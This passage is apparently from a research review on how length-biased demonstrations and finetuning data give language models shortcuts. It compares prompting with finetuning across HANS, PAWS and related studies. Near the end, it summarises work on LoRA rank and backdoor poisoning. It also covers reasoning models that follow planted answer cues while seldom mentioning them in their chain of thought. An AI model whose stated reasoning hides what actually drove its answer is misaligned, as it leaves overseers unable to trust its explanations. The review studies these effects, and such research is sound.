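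A skewed prompt can also have a larger effect in one direction than the other. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether another model's answers to questions about videos were acceptable. They kept 200 answers fixed and varied the judge's four demonstrations. With two "Yes" and two "No" verdicts, the judge accepted about 55% of the answers, close to the 56.5% that people accepted. Three "Yes" verdicts raised this to 86%, but three "No" verdicts did not lower it, as the judge still accepted 58%. The demonstrations with three "Yes" verdicts also had a different mix of question types, so the label count may not explain the whole increase.

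### Variation between random draws

A single random draw is a poor baseline even when its labels are balanced. In a separate experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, accuracy with one demonstration ranged from 53% to 71% over five draws. In the best draw, the demonstration appeared to add 16 points, but the average gain over all five was 5.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

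Social biases also vary between random draws of demonstrations. Guo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Amplifier*, asked models to label the emotion in sentences about men and women. With one random set of demonstrations, OPT-6.7B recognised 88% of the sad sentences about women and 42% of those about men. Without demonstrations, it recognised 52% of those about women and 68% of those about men. Across random draws, the largest gender gap for any emotion averaged 18 percentage points and reached 47. The researchers made the sentences by putting different names and pronouns into the same template and then paraphrasing them, so this variation probably comes more from the draws than from a bias in the pool.

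Recent comparisons of random and selected demonstrations suggest that the choice of examples matters most in short prompts. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotions, examples chosen for their similarity to the test input generally beat random ones. The advantage was clearest with eight or fewer demonstrations, where random results varied widely, and it narrowed from about 32 demonstrations onward. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) compared four selection methods with random choice on 18 datasets and three models. With 64 demonstrations, selection was significantly better in only 18 of 216 comparisons, probably because 64 random examples already covered most of the variety in the data.

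*Refract ICL* (2025) found that adding examples without careful selection can lower performance, even in models with very long contexts. A 16-example prompt is small enough that the choice of examples still matters. Tail sampling is itself a selection method, so it may change accuracy for reasons unrelated to the length bias.

How examples are selected can also affect how much results vary. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, picked QNLI examples that had done consistently well or badly across many prompts. Both groups gave steadier results than random examples, though random examples gave the highest accuracy when a prompt had more than one example. The biased and random runs in a length experiment may therefore need different numbers of trials to reach the same precision.

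The two arms are also sensitive to different kinds of chance. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, varied one source of randomness at a time, such as the order of the examples, and repeated this under many settings of the others. They scored each source as

importance = (spread from this source − spread from the other sources) / overall spread

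A positive score means a source of variation matters more than the others combined. For prompted models, the choice of examples had an average score of 0.25 across all datasets, while their order averaged −0.28 on two-label tasks. For BERT and RoBERTa finetuned on the same two-label tasks, order averaged 0.25 and the random starting values of some weights averaged 0.19. A prompted baseline therefore mainly needs several sets of examples, while a finetuned one also needs several training orders and sets of starting values.

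Different methods may explain why these results seem to conflict with the large order effects in GPT-3. When Pecher and colleagues varied only the order of the examples and kept everything else at one arbitrary setting, Flan-T5's scores on SST-2 had a standard deviation of 3.0 points. When they averaged over many settings, the standard deviation due to order was 0.9 points. An experiment that rearranges a single set of examples can therefore badly overestimate how much order usually matters.

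### Further controls

Other controls can separate effects that the random-sampling baseline leaves mixed together.

| Control | What the experimenter changes | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed lengths | Which label has the long examples | The learned rule from a fixed preference |
| Balanced tails | Each label gets equal numbers of very short and very long examples | The length cue from the oddity of extreme inputs |
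| Length-matched sampling | Each True example gets a False partner of the same length | Prior preference from chance length gaps |
| Zero-shot run | No demonstrations and no finetuning | Prior preference from the effect of ordinary examples |
| Shuffled labels | The same inputs get randomly reassigned labels | The effect of the inputs from that of their labels |
| Several orderings | Only the order of the examples | Order effects from the choice of examples |

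Reversing the lengths is easy, and Schoch and Ji did it throughout, but it works poorly as the only control if the two skews affect the model unequally. In the video-judging results, the judge accepted 55% of answers with balanced prompts and 86% and 58% with the two skewed prompts, so one skew added 31 points and the other had almost no effect. Averaging the two skewed rates would have wrongly suggested that the judge normally accepts 72% of answers and that each skew moves the rate by 14 points.

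The most direct way to control for odd inputs is to balance the tails, using a 16-example prompt with the four shortest and four longest inputs of each label. This prompt would have the same kind of extreme inputs as the biased prompt but almost no link between length and label. Subtracting its score instead of the random run's would bring the result closer to the effect of length itself. The subtraction would only partly remove the effect of cues tied to content. In HANS, for example, an opening adverb would probably still mark the short True examples, though not the long ones.

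Length matching pairs each True example with a False example of the same length. This improves the baseline because even a 16-example prompt has no chance difference in length between the labels. Matching also removes any length bias that the draws would have inherited from the pool, so the result no longer represents ordinary use of the dataset.

A zero-shot run gives both arms the same starting point, since the model has neither seen demonstrations nor been finetuned. If the invented model scored 0.10 zero-shot, ordinary examples would account for 0.04 of its random-run score of 0.14. That 0.04 could come from a bias in the pool, chance gaps or the prompt format. Ahmad and colleagues recommend a zero-shot run alongside balanced labels and at least four draws of examples.

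Shuffling the labels keeps the extreme inputs but breaks their link with the labels. If a prompt has eight short inputs and eight long ones, and half of the labels are True, 87% of shuffles will give the short inputs three to five True labels. Shuffling works as a control for prompting because random labels usually do little damage there, a finding that Liu reproduced. It is a poor control for finetuning because about half of the 200 training labels would be wrong, and the model would be trained to reproduce them.

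Testing several orderings takes the most computation. In their Monte Carlo experiments, Schoch and Ji drew five random sets of 20 examples and tried 20 orderings of each, measuring accuracy after every added example. Average accuracy levelled off after about eight examples, but accuracy in individual orderings kept fluctuating through the 20th. An average over trials can therefore look stable even when accuracy varies widely within the individual prompts a user would run.

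## Making the prompted and finetuned arms comparable

A random-sampling baseline shows how much bias each arm picks up, but the arms can still differ for reasons other than prompting versus finetuning. If the prompted model is larger or the finetuned one saw more examples, either could explain the result. Both differences were present in the early evidence that prompting is more robust.

### The early evidence for prompting

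Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, gave a GPT-3 model 16 random demonstrations from MNLI and tested it on HANS. They did the same with demonstrations from the Quora question pairs and tested it on PAWS. They compared it with BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, both finetuned on the full training sets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test data | BERT, finetuned | RoBERTa, finetuned | GPT-3, prompted |
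|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.2 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| HANS | 71.4 | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| Quora | 91.3 | 89.0 | 83.5 |
| PAWS | 40.1 | 39.5 | 73.7 |

Si and colleagues judged robustness by the drop in accuracy from the ordinary test data to the challenge set. From MNLI to HANS, accuracy fell 2.3 points for GPT-3 and 12.0 for RoBERTa, but RoBERTa was still more accurate on HANS. GPT-3's drop was small partly because its MNLI accuracy was 11.5 points lower than RoBERTa's. GPT-3 also relied on two of the three rules of thumb that HANS tests. On items where the rule gives the wrong answer, it got 97% right for word overlap, but only 54% when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise and 42% when it is a complete phrase within the premise.

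GPT-3's advantage looks stronger on PAWS, where it beat both finetuned models by more than 30 points, but a model that always gave the same answer might have scored almost as well. 71.8% of the PAWS pairs drawn from Quora, which Si and colleagues may have used, have the same label. Another GPT-3 version of the same size scored 42.4% with 16 demonstrations, hardly better than BERT, so neither prompting nor size was enough by itself.

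The arms also differed in model size, pretraining and number of examples, so the comparison can't show what caused the gap. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as RoBERTa's 354 million. The finetuned models were trained on whole training sets, while GPT-3 had 16 examples in its prompt.

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, covered much more ground. They tested over 350 models, from 11 million to 175 billion parameters. All but the zero-shot models learned from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and then answered questions from 15 other datasets. Models that do better on SQuAD usually do better elsewhere too, so the researchers fitted a trend to the fully finetuned models and measured how far other models were above it:

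effective robustness = score on the other datasets − score the trend predicts from the SQuAD score

Prompted models were well above the trend, with or without demonstrations, but that does not mean they gave better answers. The best finetuned model beat the best prompted one by more than 10 points on SQuAD and did about as well on the other datasets.

The difference in model size between the arms may affect the comparison. Awadalla and colleagues also concluded that size has little effect on robustness, but their evidence came from finetuned BERT and GPT-2 models, and the largest GPT-2 has only about 1.5 billion parameters. Size can matter in the prompted arm, since on one of the 15 datasets prompting gave an advantage only to two of the larger models. The datasets also differ from SQuAD in many ways at once, such as source and subject, whereas a challenge set targets one known shortcut.

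### The same models in both arms

Mosbach and colleagues removed the size difference by running both arms on the same seven OPT models, which range from 125 million to 30 billion parameters and were all pretrained on the same text. Each arm got 16 labelled examples, split evenly between two labels, from MNLI (without its neutral items), RTE or the Quora pairs. They repeated everything with 10 different sets of examples. They tested the models given MNLI or RTE examples on the word-overlap part of HANS, and the models given Quora pairs on PAWS.

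The finetuned arm used **pattern-based finetuning**, which formats each example as a prompt and trains the model to answer "Yes" or "No", instead of adding a new output layer for the labels. Training updated all the weights and went through the examples 40 times. All 16 examples fit in one batch, so this took 40 updates.

The table gives the finetuned arm's average HANS accuracy minus the prompted arm's, in percentage points, for models of the same size. The columns differ in whether the researchers chose which saved version of the finetuned model to test by its accuracy on ordinary items from the training dataset ("in domain") or on HANS.

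| Model size | RTE, chosen in domain | RTE, chosen on HANS | MNLI, chosen in domain | MNLI, chosen on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | +2 | +3 | +1 | +5 |
| 2.7B | +3 | +11 | +1 | +4 |
| 6.7B | +12 | +15 | +9 | +12 |
| 13B | +11 | +14 | +8 | +11 |
| 30B | −2 | +6 | 0 | +10 |

At the two smallest sizes, the prompted and finetuned models scored within about 2 points of each other. Mosbach and colleagues tested each difference against the variation between runs, and no prompted model did significantly better on HANS than the finetuned model of the same size. Prompting did better only when a large prompted model was compared with a much smaller finetuned one. When checkpoints were chosen by in-domain performance, the prompted 30B model beat the finetuned 125M model by 11 points with examples from RTE and by 7 with examples from MNLI. The comparison between GPT-3 and RoBERTa also paired a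 large prompted model with a smaller finetuned one, and the difference in size was even larger.

The scores are modest. The prompted 30B model averaged 60.5% on HANS with RTE demonstrations and 56.7% with MNLI ones. Adding the published differences to these scores gives about 64% and 61% for the finetuned 13B model. Most of the smaller prompted models stayed near 50%, where overall HANS accuracy can't distinguish guessing from full use of the shortcut. These results therefore do not measure how much each arm relied on the shortcut.

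Mosbach and colleagues conclude that at 30B parameters, finetuning does better than in-context learning both in domain and on the challenge sets, but their averages are more mixed. When checkpoints were chosen on in-domain data, the finetuned 30B model was 1 point ahead of the prompted one on ordinary RTE items and 6 points behind on ordinary MNLI items.

The Quora experiments are hard to interpret because both arms did poorly. Only 10 of the 70 finetuned models were more accurate than always giving the most common answer, and the prompted 30B model averaged 42.0%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Mosbach and colleagues suspect that OPT is too small compared with GPT-3. The answer words may be another cause. As they describe the set-up, "Yes" stands for pairs that are not duplicates and "No" for pairs that are, although one of their prompts asks whether both questions ask the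 same thing. Unless that description is mistaken, the prompted arm had to learn to give the opposite of the natural answer.

The HANS result extends beyond OPT. Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE experiment with five Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. When they chose checkpoints by in-domain performance, finetuning beat in-context learning on HANS by 2 to 8 points at four sizes and matched it at the other.

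### Choosing a checkpoint

A finetuned model changes with every update, so the experimenter has to choose which saved version, or **checkpoint**, to test, and that choice can change the result of the comparison. At 30B, choosing by HANS accuracy instead of in-domain accuracy turned the finetuned model's 2-point deficit after RTE into a 6-point lead, and a tie after MNLI into a 10-point lead. It also widened the finetuned model's deficit on ordinary MNLI items from 6 points to 10.

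The rule for choosing a checkpoint matters so much because HANS accuracy can change sharply during training, as it did after about 75 updates in some runs with 128 examples. At the last checkpoint, some models finetuned on RTE did well on HANS, but most models finetuned on MNLI did badly.

Choosing checkpoints by challenge-set accuracy favours the finetuned arm, since a prompted model has no checkpoints. The nearest equivalent for prompting would be to choose demonstrations by challenge-set accuracy. With MNLI demonstrations, the prompted 30B model averaged 56.7% on HANS, but its best run reached 72.3%. The finetuned 30B model averaged about 67% with its checkpoints chosen on HANS. An experimenter who chose both checkpoints and demonstrations by HANS accuracy might therefore have found no advantage for finetuning.

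A small number of challenge items is enough to choose a checkpoint. Mosbach and colleagues finetuned the 13B model on three samples of 128 examples. During training, they measured its accuracy on the full challenge set and on 50 random items from it. The two measures had a correlation of 0.99, which was this high because accuracy varied so widely during training. Fifty items give a standard error of about 7 points when accuracy is near 50%, so they are enough to distinguish a checkpoint that scores 50% from one that scores 80%, but not two that are 5 points apart.

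The experimenter also has to know the shortcut in advance to write those 50 items, and could use them as training examples or demonstrations instead. Choosing the checkpoint that does best on a challenge set is a more serious problem in an experiment with a planted bias. It selects the checkpoint that picked up the least bias, which hides the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

### LoRA and full finetuning

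Many finetuned arms use LoRA to save memory. On RTE with 16 examples, Mosbach and colleagues found that LoRA and full finetuning gave very similar accuracy, both in domain and on HANS, even though LoRA freezes the original weights and might be expected to preserve more of the model's pretrained abilities. Both did better overall than finetuning with a newly added output layer. Awadalla and colleagues also found that LoRA and similar methods were about as robust as full finetuning on their question-answering datasets.

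A LoRA arm can therefore probably substitute for full finetuning in a comparison with prompting. But the direct evidence on a challenge set comes from only one dataset, 16 examples and checkpoints chosen on HANS. Choosing checkpoints this way could hide a difference between LoRA and full finetuning, for example if one produced good checkpoints more often than the other.

### Why more training data hurt a smaller model

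Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, found that pattern-based finetuning teaches the word-overlap shortcut. They finetuned RoBERTa-large, which has about 350 million parameters, on 16 to 512 examples per label. Before finetuning, with no demonstrations, it scored 51.1% on MNLI and 62.6% on HANS. With 512 examples per label, it scored 84.3% on MNLI and 54.8% on HANS. Its accuracy fell below 10% on the HANS items where word overlap is misleading and reached 100% on those where it gives the right answer. The loss was larger on PAWS than on HANS overall. The model's F1 on PAWS, a score that penalises both false alarms and misses, fell from 51.8 to 29.6.

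Training on more examples also means more updates, so Utama and colleagues checked whether the number of updates explained the decline. They finetuned on 32 examples per label for up to 50 passes. Accuracy on the misleading items dropped early and then levelled off, and overall HANS accuracy stayed higher than after the same number of updates on the larger set. The decline therefore came mainly from the additional examples. Few of those examples contradict the word-overlap rule, so adding more mostly adds support for it. With three other prompt templates, HANS accuracy also fell, from 61–62% to 53–56%.

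They could undo part of the damage by penalising changes to the pretrained weights. If θᵢ is a weight during training and θᵢ* is its pretrained value, the quantity that training minimises becomes

α × (ordinary training loss) + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × Σ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α rises during training, so the penalty matters most at the start. With 512 examples per label, HANS accuracy rose from 54.8% to 60.2%, recovering about two thirds of the lost accuracy. MNLI accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. On PAWS, the penalty recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. The pretrained model evidently had some ability to resist the shortcut, and ordinary finetuning weakened that ability.

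Mosbach and colleagues found the opposite in their larger models, whose HANS accuracy rose with more finetuning examples. They attribute the conflicting results to model size. Their smallest models support this explanation, because they improved in domain with more data but stayed low on HANS, much as RoBERTa did.

Size is the most likely cause, but the models were also pretrained differently. RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words, while OPT learned to continue text. The amounts of data also barely overlap. MNLI has three labels, so 512 examples per label means 1,536 in total, and Mosbach and colleagues stopped at 128. Nobody has shown that a 13-billion-parameter model would still improve on HANS after 1,536 randomly chosen MNLI examples in this set-up. There is some reason to doubt it, because Awadalla and colleagues found that going from 16 to 1,024 finetuning examples lowered effective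 robustness in their GPT models, although those models were also small.

### Equal resources and a common metric

Ghosh and colleagues argue that a fair comparison requires more than using the same model in both arms. It also requires a precisely specified task, equal resources for each arm, and a metric whose values mean the same thing in both. Public datasets make it hard to specify the task precisely, because a model may have seen the test items in pretraining and the line between familiar and unfamiliar data is vague.

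They therefore invented languages with no meaning. Each one has a grammar that replaces symbols step by step until only basic tokens, such as digits, remain. In one grammar, the symbol A10 becomes either "3 1" or "1 2 3", with equal probability. The model has to pick up the pattern from sample strings, without any instruction.

Both arms got the same strings, from 1 up to 1,024 or as many as the prompt allowed. The finetuned arm could train on the strings for up to 50 passes, and the prompted arm could repeat them up to 16 times. The researchers compared each arm at its best setting. They tested 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters.

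For the metric, one could compare the **loss** on new strings, which is low when a model finds a string probable. But the prompted model processes each string after a long list of examples and the finetuned model processes it alone with different weights, so a given loss does not mean the same thing in both arms. Loss can also fall on incorrect strings as training proceeds. Ghosh and colleagues instead tested whether a model has lower loss on correct strings than on strings with one random edit that breaks the grammar. They summarised this with the AUC (area under the curve), which can be written as

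AUC = probability that a random correct string has lower loss than a random incorrect one

A model that can't separate the two has an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates them perfectly has an AUC of 1. Adding a constant to every loss in one arm does not change that arm's AUC.

With enough examples, such as 512, every finetuned model had an AUC above 0.99. Prompted models varied much more. With up to 32 examples, their average AUC was 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families, 0.64 for OPT, 0.61 for Pythia and 0.59 for Llama-3. With the same number of examples, finetuning did better than prompting in most models, but prompting came close in Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Changing the tokens while keeping the grammar also affected prompting more than finetuning, and prompting did worst with tokens that are rare in pretraining.

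These family differences matter for the HANS results because OPT and Pythia are among the weaker families at learning from a prompt. The advantage Mosbach and colleagues found for finetuning might be smaller in Qwen or Mistral models of the same size. Using models of the same size in both arms removes one confound, but the result can still depend on the model family.

Ghosh and colleagues made the other languages on which the two arms tied by changing one to five rules of the original grammar, and both arms did well only on the languages closest to the original. On MNLI, finetuning did better than prompting, both on the kinds of text in its examples and on other kinds. They attribute this different result to the vagueness of natural datasets, and suspect that Qwen-2.5-7B had seen MNLI before. Neither test used a challenge set.

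They also asked whether the two arms have a similar **inductive bias**, meaning the assumptions a learner relies on when its examples don't settle what the pattern is. They measured this by correlating the two arms' losses on the same test strings. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. They conclude that the arms generalise similarly when they have only partly learned a language and differ more as they master it.

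The two arms are similar early on partly because they start as the same model. With no examples, their losses would be identical, so some correlation should remain after a few examples even if the arms learn in different ways. If the pattern extends to shortcuts, two arms that look alike with 16 examples may behave differently with several hundred.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the HANS comparison fails the metric requirement because it relies on accuracy. But they use nearly the same test on MNLI, which weakens the objection. Mosbach and colleagues counted an answer as correct when the model gave the right word, "Yes" or "No", a higher probability than the wrong one. On MNLI, Ghosh and colleagues compare the loss of the correct label with that of an incorrect one.

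A constant leaning towards one answer affects accuracy but not AUC. Suppose a prompted model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 on the HANS items where "Yes" is correct and 0.6 on the others. It separates the two kinds perfectly, so its AUC is 1, but it always answers "Yes", so its accuracy is 50%. Such leanings are common in prompted models, and Mosbach and colleagues did not correct for them, so their prompted arm may have been better than its accuracy suggests.

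### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Model: use the same pretrained model in both arms, at several sizes and from more than one family. At least one family should be good at learning from prompts.

2. Examples: give both arms identical examples, since the same number drawn separately adds chance differences. The prompt limits how many are possible. For OPT, 32 RTE examples are already too long. Schoch and Ji used 16 demonstrations but 200 finetuning examples, and a second finetuned arm with the same 16 would separate the effect of the route from that of the amount of data.

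3. Template: use the same wording and answer words in both arms, or try the same set of templates in each. In the HANS comparison the finetuned arm had only a question mark after each pair, while the prompted arm had the words "question" and "answer" and the choice "Yes or No?".

4. Tuning effort: try a similar number of settings in each arm and report them all. Ghosh and colleagues point out that Awadalla and colleagues finetuned for only two to five passes, and that Yin and colleagues (2024), who also favoured prompting, used one. Their own study did not search widely over learning rates or batch sizes.

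5. Checkpoint rule: fix it before looking at the challenge set. The last checkpoint or the best one on held-out ordinary data will do. Any result with checkpoints chosen on the challenge set belongs next to a prompted result with demonstrations chosen the same way.

6. Metric: report accuracy for each label, with and without the spurious feature, along with the bias score. Accuracy on ordinary items should accompany both, because a model that has not learned the task can also have a small drop on a challenge set.

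7. Compute: report the cost of training and the cost per test item. Finetuning on 16 examples for 40 passes means processing 640 examples, and training on an example costs roughly three times as much as running the model on it, so the total is about 1,920 ordinary runs. A prompt with 16 demonstrations adds 16 examples to every test item and therefore costs more after about 120 items, unless the software stores the processed demonstrations and reuses them.

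## What each route absorbed from length-biased examples

Schoch and Ji tested five models: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 billion), Mistral (7 billion), OPT (6.7 billion), and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). They used 16 demonstrations for in-context learning and 200 examples for finetuning with LoRA.

Models picked up the length bias under both prompting and finetuning. When one label had short examples and the other had long ones, models lost accuracy on inputs whose length did not match the examples for their label. Schoch and Ji show this in bar charts for HANS and PAWS-X but give no table of accuracies or bias scores, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

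HANS and PAWS-X have two of the three largest validation sets in the study, so noise is unlikely to explain the pattern there. But both are deliberately difficult, and a model that struggles to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing may rely more on length than in an easy task, such as judging film reviews.

### Number of demonstrations

Schoch and Ji gave Llama 3 and GPT-Neo between 2 and 32 demonstrations. The models generally began to show the bias at around 8, and it typically grew stronger with more demonstrations.

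Adding demonstrations narrows the length gap in most datasets. The gap does not narrow in HANS, and in PAWS-X it narrows only slightly, from 59 words to 54 when the False examples are longer. Because the bias grew even as the gap narrowed, Schoch and Ji conclude that the number of examples is a key factor.

Probability may explain why. With one demonstration per label, every feature that differs between the two inputs predicts the label perfectly, and length is only one of many. With eight demonstrations, an irrelevant feature that ranks the inputs in random order has a 1 in 35 chance of separating the labels perfectly, and with sixteen the chance is 1 in 6,435. Extra demonstrations therefore rule out most accidental patterns, but a planted length bias still fits every example.

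*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared a pool of demonstrations that fit several possible rules with a pool that fit only one, using models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. With two, four or eight demonstrations, the models were more accurate with the second pool, and its advantage generally grew with the number of demonstrations. Length-biased demonstrations are ambiguous like those in the first pool, since both the task and the length rule explain every label.

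Schoch and Ji infer that long prompts carry a greater risk of bias. That is plausible, but they tested at most 32 demonstrations, and many current models can take hundreds.

### Model size

Schoch and Ji tested the effect of model size on four OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They found length bias across the range, but it did not consistently rise or fall with size. The amount of bias a model learned depended on the combination of model and dataset.

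The OPT results do not show that larger models can be more vulnerable to shortcuts in demonstrations, although Schoch and Ji cite the length experiments as evidence for this in their later survey.

These results are also weak evidence that size makes no difference. Mosbach and colleagues found that most of their smaller prompted OPT models stayed near 50% on HANS. If a model can barely do the task, a change in its bias may reflect a change in its general ability. Schoch and Ji stopped at 8 billion parameters because each experiment ran on a single graphics processor. They believe their results extend to larger models but did not test any.

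### Size of the length gap

A wider gap in length between the labels' examples produced a larger difference in accuracy between short and long inputs. But Llama 3 still showed a bias with the mildest HANS samples, where the gap averages about two words.

Such a small gap is close to what chance produces. The published averages imply that HANS lengths have a standard deviation of at least 2.3 words within the True label. If the False label is similar, a random prompt with 16 demonstrations will typically have a gap of at least

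2 × 2.3 / √16 ≈ 1.2 words

If Llama 3 really does respond to a gap of two words, many ordinary HANS prompts will bias it slightly by accident.

The evidence for such a sensitive response is weaker than that for the extreme samples. The charts for the milder samples show only the two biased arrangements, with no random-sampling baseline. The model may also have responded to the HANS sentence templates rather than to length.

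### Why the results don't rank the two routes

Schoch and Ji use finetuning as a point of comparison and do not claim that either route absorbs more bias. Their design could not show which one does, because in-context learning and finetuning used different sets of examples.

The finetuned models had 12.5 times as many examples as the prompted ones. If the number of examples matters as much in finetuning as in prompting, this alone could make the finetuned models more biased.

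The larger sample also reaches further into the middle of the length distribution. The table compares the length gap in the two arms when the True examples are short and the False examples are long. Schoch and Ji do not report the gap for the 200 finetuning examples, but it must lie between the gaps they report for smaller and larger samples. Those are the 25% and 50% pools in WNLI, and the 32-demonstration prompts and 25% pools in the other datasets.

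| Dataset | Share of training data used for finetuning | Gap in 16 demonstrations (words) | Gap in 200 finetuning examples (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 31% | 62 | 19–31 |
| RTE | 8% | 197 | 90–180 |
| MRPC | 5% | 51 | 29–48 |
| HANS | 0.7% | 14 | 7–14 |
| PAWS-X | 0.4% | 55 | 28–54 |
| SST-2 | 0.3% | 50 | 19–49 |
| QNLI | 0.2% | 160 | 35–143 |

In the four largest datasets, the true figure is probably near the top of the range, because 200 examples are a small share of the data. The two arms therefore had a similar length contrast in HANS and PAWS-X, and their data differed mainly in the number of examples.

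On WNLI, finetuning used more examples than in-context learning, but with at most half the contrast. More examples should increase the bias and weaker contrast should reduce it, but nobody knows which effect is stronger. Schoch and Ji describe Llama 3 as length-biased after finetuning on WNLI, so the weaker contrast was apparently enough to produce a bias. WNLI has only 71 validation inputs, too few for a precise comparison.

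For at least one dataset, a fairer test could have given the prompted model the same examples as the finetuned one. Two hundred HANS examples come to about 4,000 words, which fits within Llama 3's limit of 8,192 tokens.

### How the finetuning settings could change the result

Even with identical examples, the result would depend on the finetuning settings. Schoch and Ji do not report the LoRA rank, the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. A single pass over 200 examples at a low learning rate might barely change a model, while many passes could teach it both the task and the shortcut thoroughly.

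*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) tested LoRA ranks from 4 to 512 on data containing a backdoor, a trigger that an attacker has paired with a chosen output. Higher ranks made models less resistant to the backdoor, while performance after training on clean data stayed stable. A backdoor is a deliberately planted shortcut, so a model finetuned at high rank might also absorb more length bias, and ordinary accuracy would not reveal it. In the same study, however, low ranks did worse against poisoning that aims only to damage performance.

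The share of the model's parameters that training updates may also matter. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which simulates how susceptible different groups are to misinformation, measured how often a model's prediction changed when the researchers removed or altered a shortcut feature. On one test set, a fully finetuned Qwen model changed its prediction in 11% of cases, while a Qwen model with only its output head tuned never did. Most of the other differences were small.

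Finetuning can also use different training objectives. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared supervised finetuning, which trains a model to reproduce correct answers, with two methods that train it on preferences between good and bad answers. The preference-based methods were sometimes more robust in mathematical reasoning, but supervised finetuning did better in complex tasks that required using a lot of context.

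Finetuning can also fail to transmit a planted bias. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train an agent that could search the web or run Python code. They planted search-related cues in factual training questions, where searching was useful, then added the cues to mathematics problems at test time. One cue raised their measure of unnecessary searches by 19.9 on one mathematics test and 39.2 on another. Code-related cues planted in mathematics training problems had almost no effect on one factual test and raised unnecessary Python use by at most 3.8 on another.

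The training data had the same imbalance in both cases, but during training accuracy rose steadily on the factual questions and stayed fairly flat on the mathematics. The agent may have picked up a shortcut only where it was also learning the task. If the same is true of supervised finetuning, a finetuned model may show little length bias simply because it learned little from its examples.

### Biased prompts are sometimes longer

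Prompt length complicates the prompted arm. Choosing extreme inputs can make the whole prompt longer than choosing inputs at random would, and prompt length affects models regardless of what the demonstrations contain.

In HANS and PAWS-X, the biased and random prompts are about equally long, because the short examples offset the long ones. With 16 demonstrations, the HANS examples total about 320 words in the biased prompt and 330 in the random one, and the PAWS-X examples total about 900 in both. In RTE, the biased prompt has about 1,900 words when the False inputs are long, and a random prompt has about 1,040. In QNLI, the biased prompt has about 3,000 words when the True inputs are long, four times as many as a random one.

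*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) reports an experiment to separate the effect of prompt length from that of content. The researchers replaced demonstrations with random tokens of the same total length and measured how the internal representations of 12 models changed. In the model that demonstrations harmed most, length accounted for 79% of the change.

Adding irrelevant text to a question can also change a model's answer. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that longer additions generally made answers less stable, even in recent models. By one measure, the effect in GPT-5.4 kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while in GPT-5.5 it levelled off after 100. The length of the added text also changed which questions were affected. This instability would probably hide a length bias more often than it would look like one, but it makes the RTE and QNLI results harder to interpret.

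Some of the prompts were also too long for OPT and GPT-Neo, which can process at most 2,048 tokens. Text rarely has fewer tokens than words, so the 3,000-word QNLI prompts can't have fit, and the 1,900-word RTE prompts probably didn't either. Schoch and Ji do not explain how they handled this. If their software cut off the beginning of each prompt, as is common, these models saw fewer than 16 demonstrations and perhaps an uneven mix of labels. The main HANS and PAWS-X results do not have this problem.

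### Larger models and reasoning models

Nobody appears to have repeated the length comparison with larger models, hundreds of demonstrations, or reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The closest newer studies use surface features other than length, and they test prompting without a comparable finetuned model.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested three reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, the prompt began with easy questions that had a black square beside each correct answer. The final question had a square beside an option that might be wrong. Across several kinds of cue, including this one, the reasoning models switched to the suggested answer about 10–30% of the time. Random variation and small changes to the prompt caused switches only 1–5% of the time.

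When the square changed a model's answer, the model usually didn't mention this in its reasoning. The Qwen reasoning model described the square's influence in 17% of such cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 25%, and the Gemini reasoning model in 35%. Someone reading the chain of thought would therefore miss most of these shortcuts.

A black square is a much more obvious cue than length. A model might reasonably assume that the user put it there to mark the answer, and the models sometimes explicitly cited the format of the examples in their reasoning. The square might also have influenced the models without any examples, so the experiment does not isolate what they learned from the examples.

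Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did separate these effects. They gave models that process images 100 questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. The cues included a written hint, asterisks around one answer, and the order of the options. Each model answered with no examples, with 25 ordinary examples, or with 25 examples in which the cue always pointed to the right answer.

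They measured reliance on a cue as

accuracy gap = accuracy when the cue points to the right answer − accuracy when it points to the wrong one

This is closely related to the bias score. For a task with two labels, Bias@C can be rearranged as

(accuracy on label 1 with the feature + accuracy on label 0 without it) − (accuracy on label 1 without the feature + accuracy on label 0 with it)

The first bracket covers inputs where the feature points to the right label, and the second covers inputs where it points to the wrong one. If both labels count equally, Bias@C is twice the accuracy gap, so a bias score of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 37.5 percentage points.

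Biased examples significantly widened the gap in reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, but not in the other models. The other models generally had larger gaps already, so the examples may have had less room to increase their bias, and the result does not show that they were more robust. All groups had substantial gaps even with ordinary examples or none.

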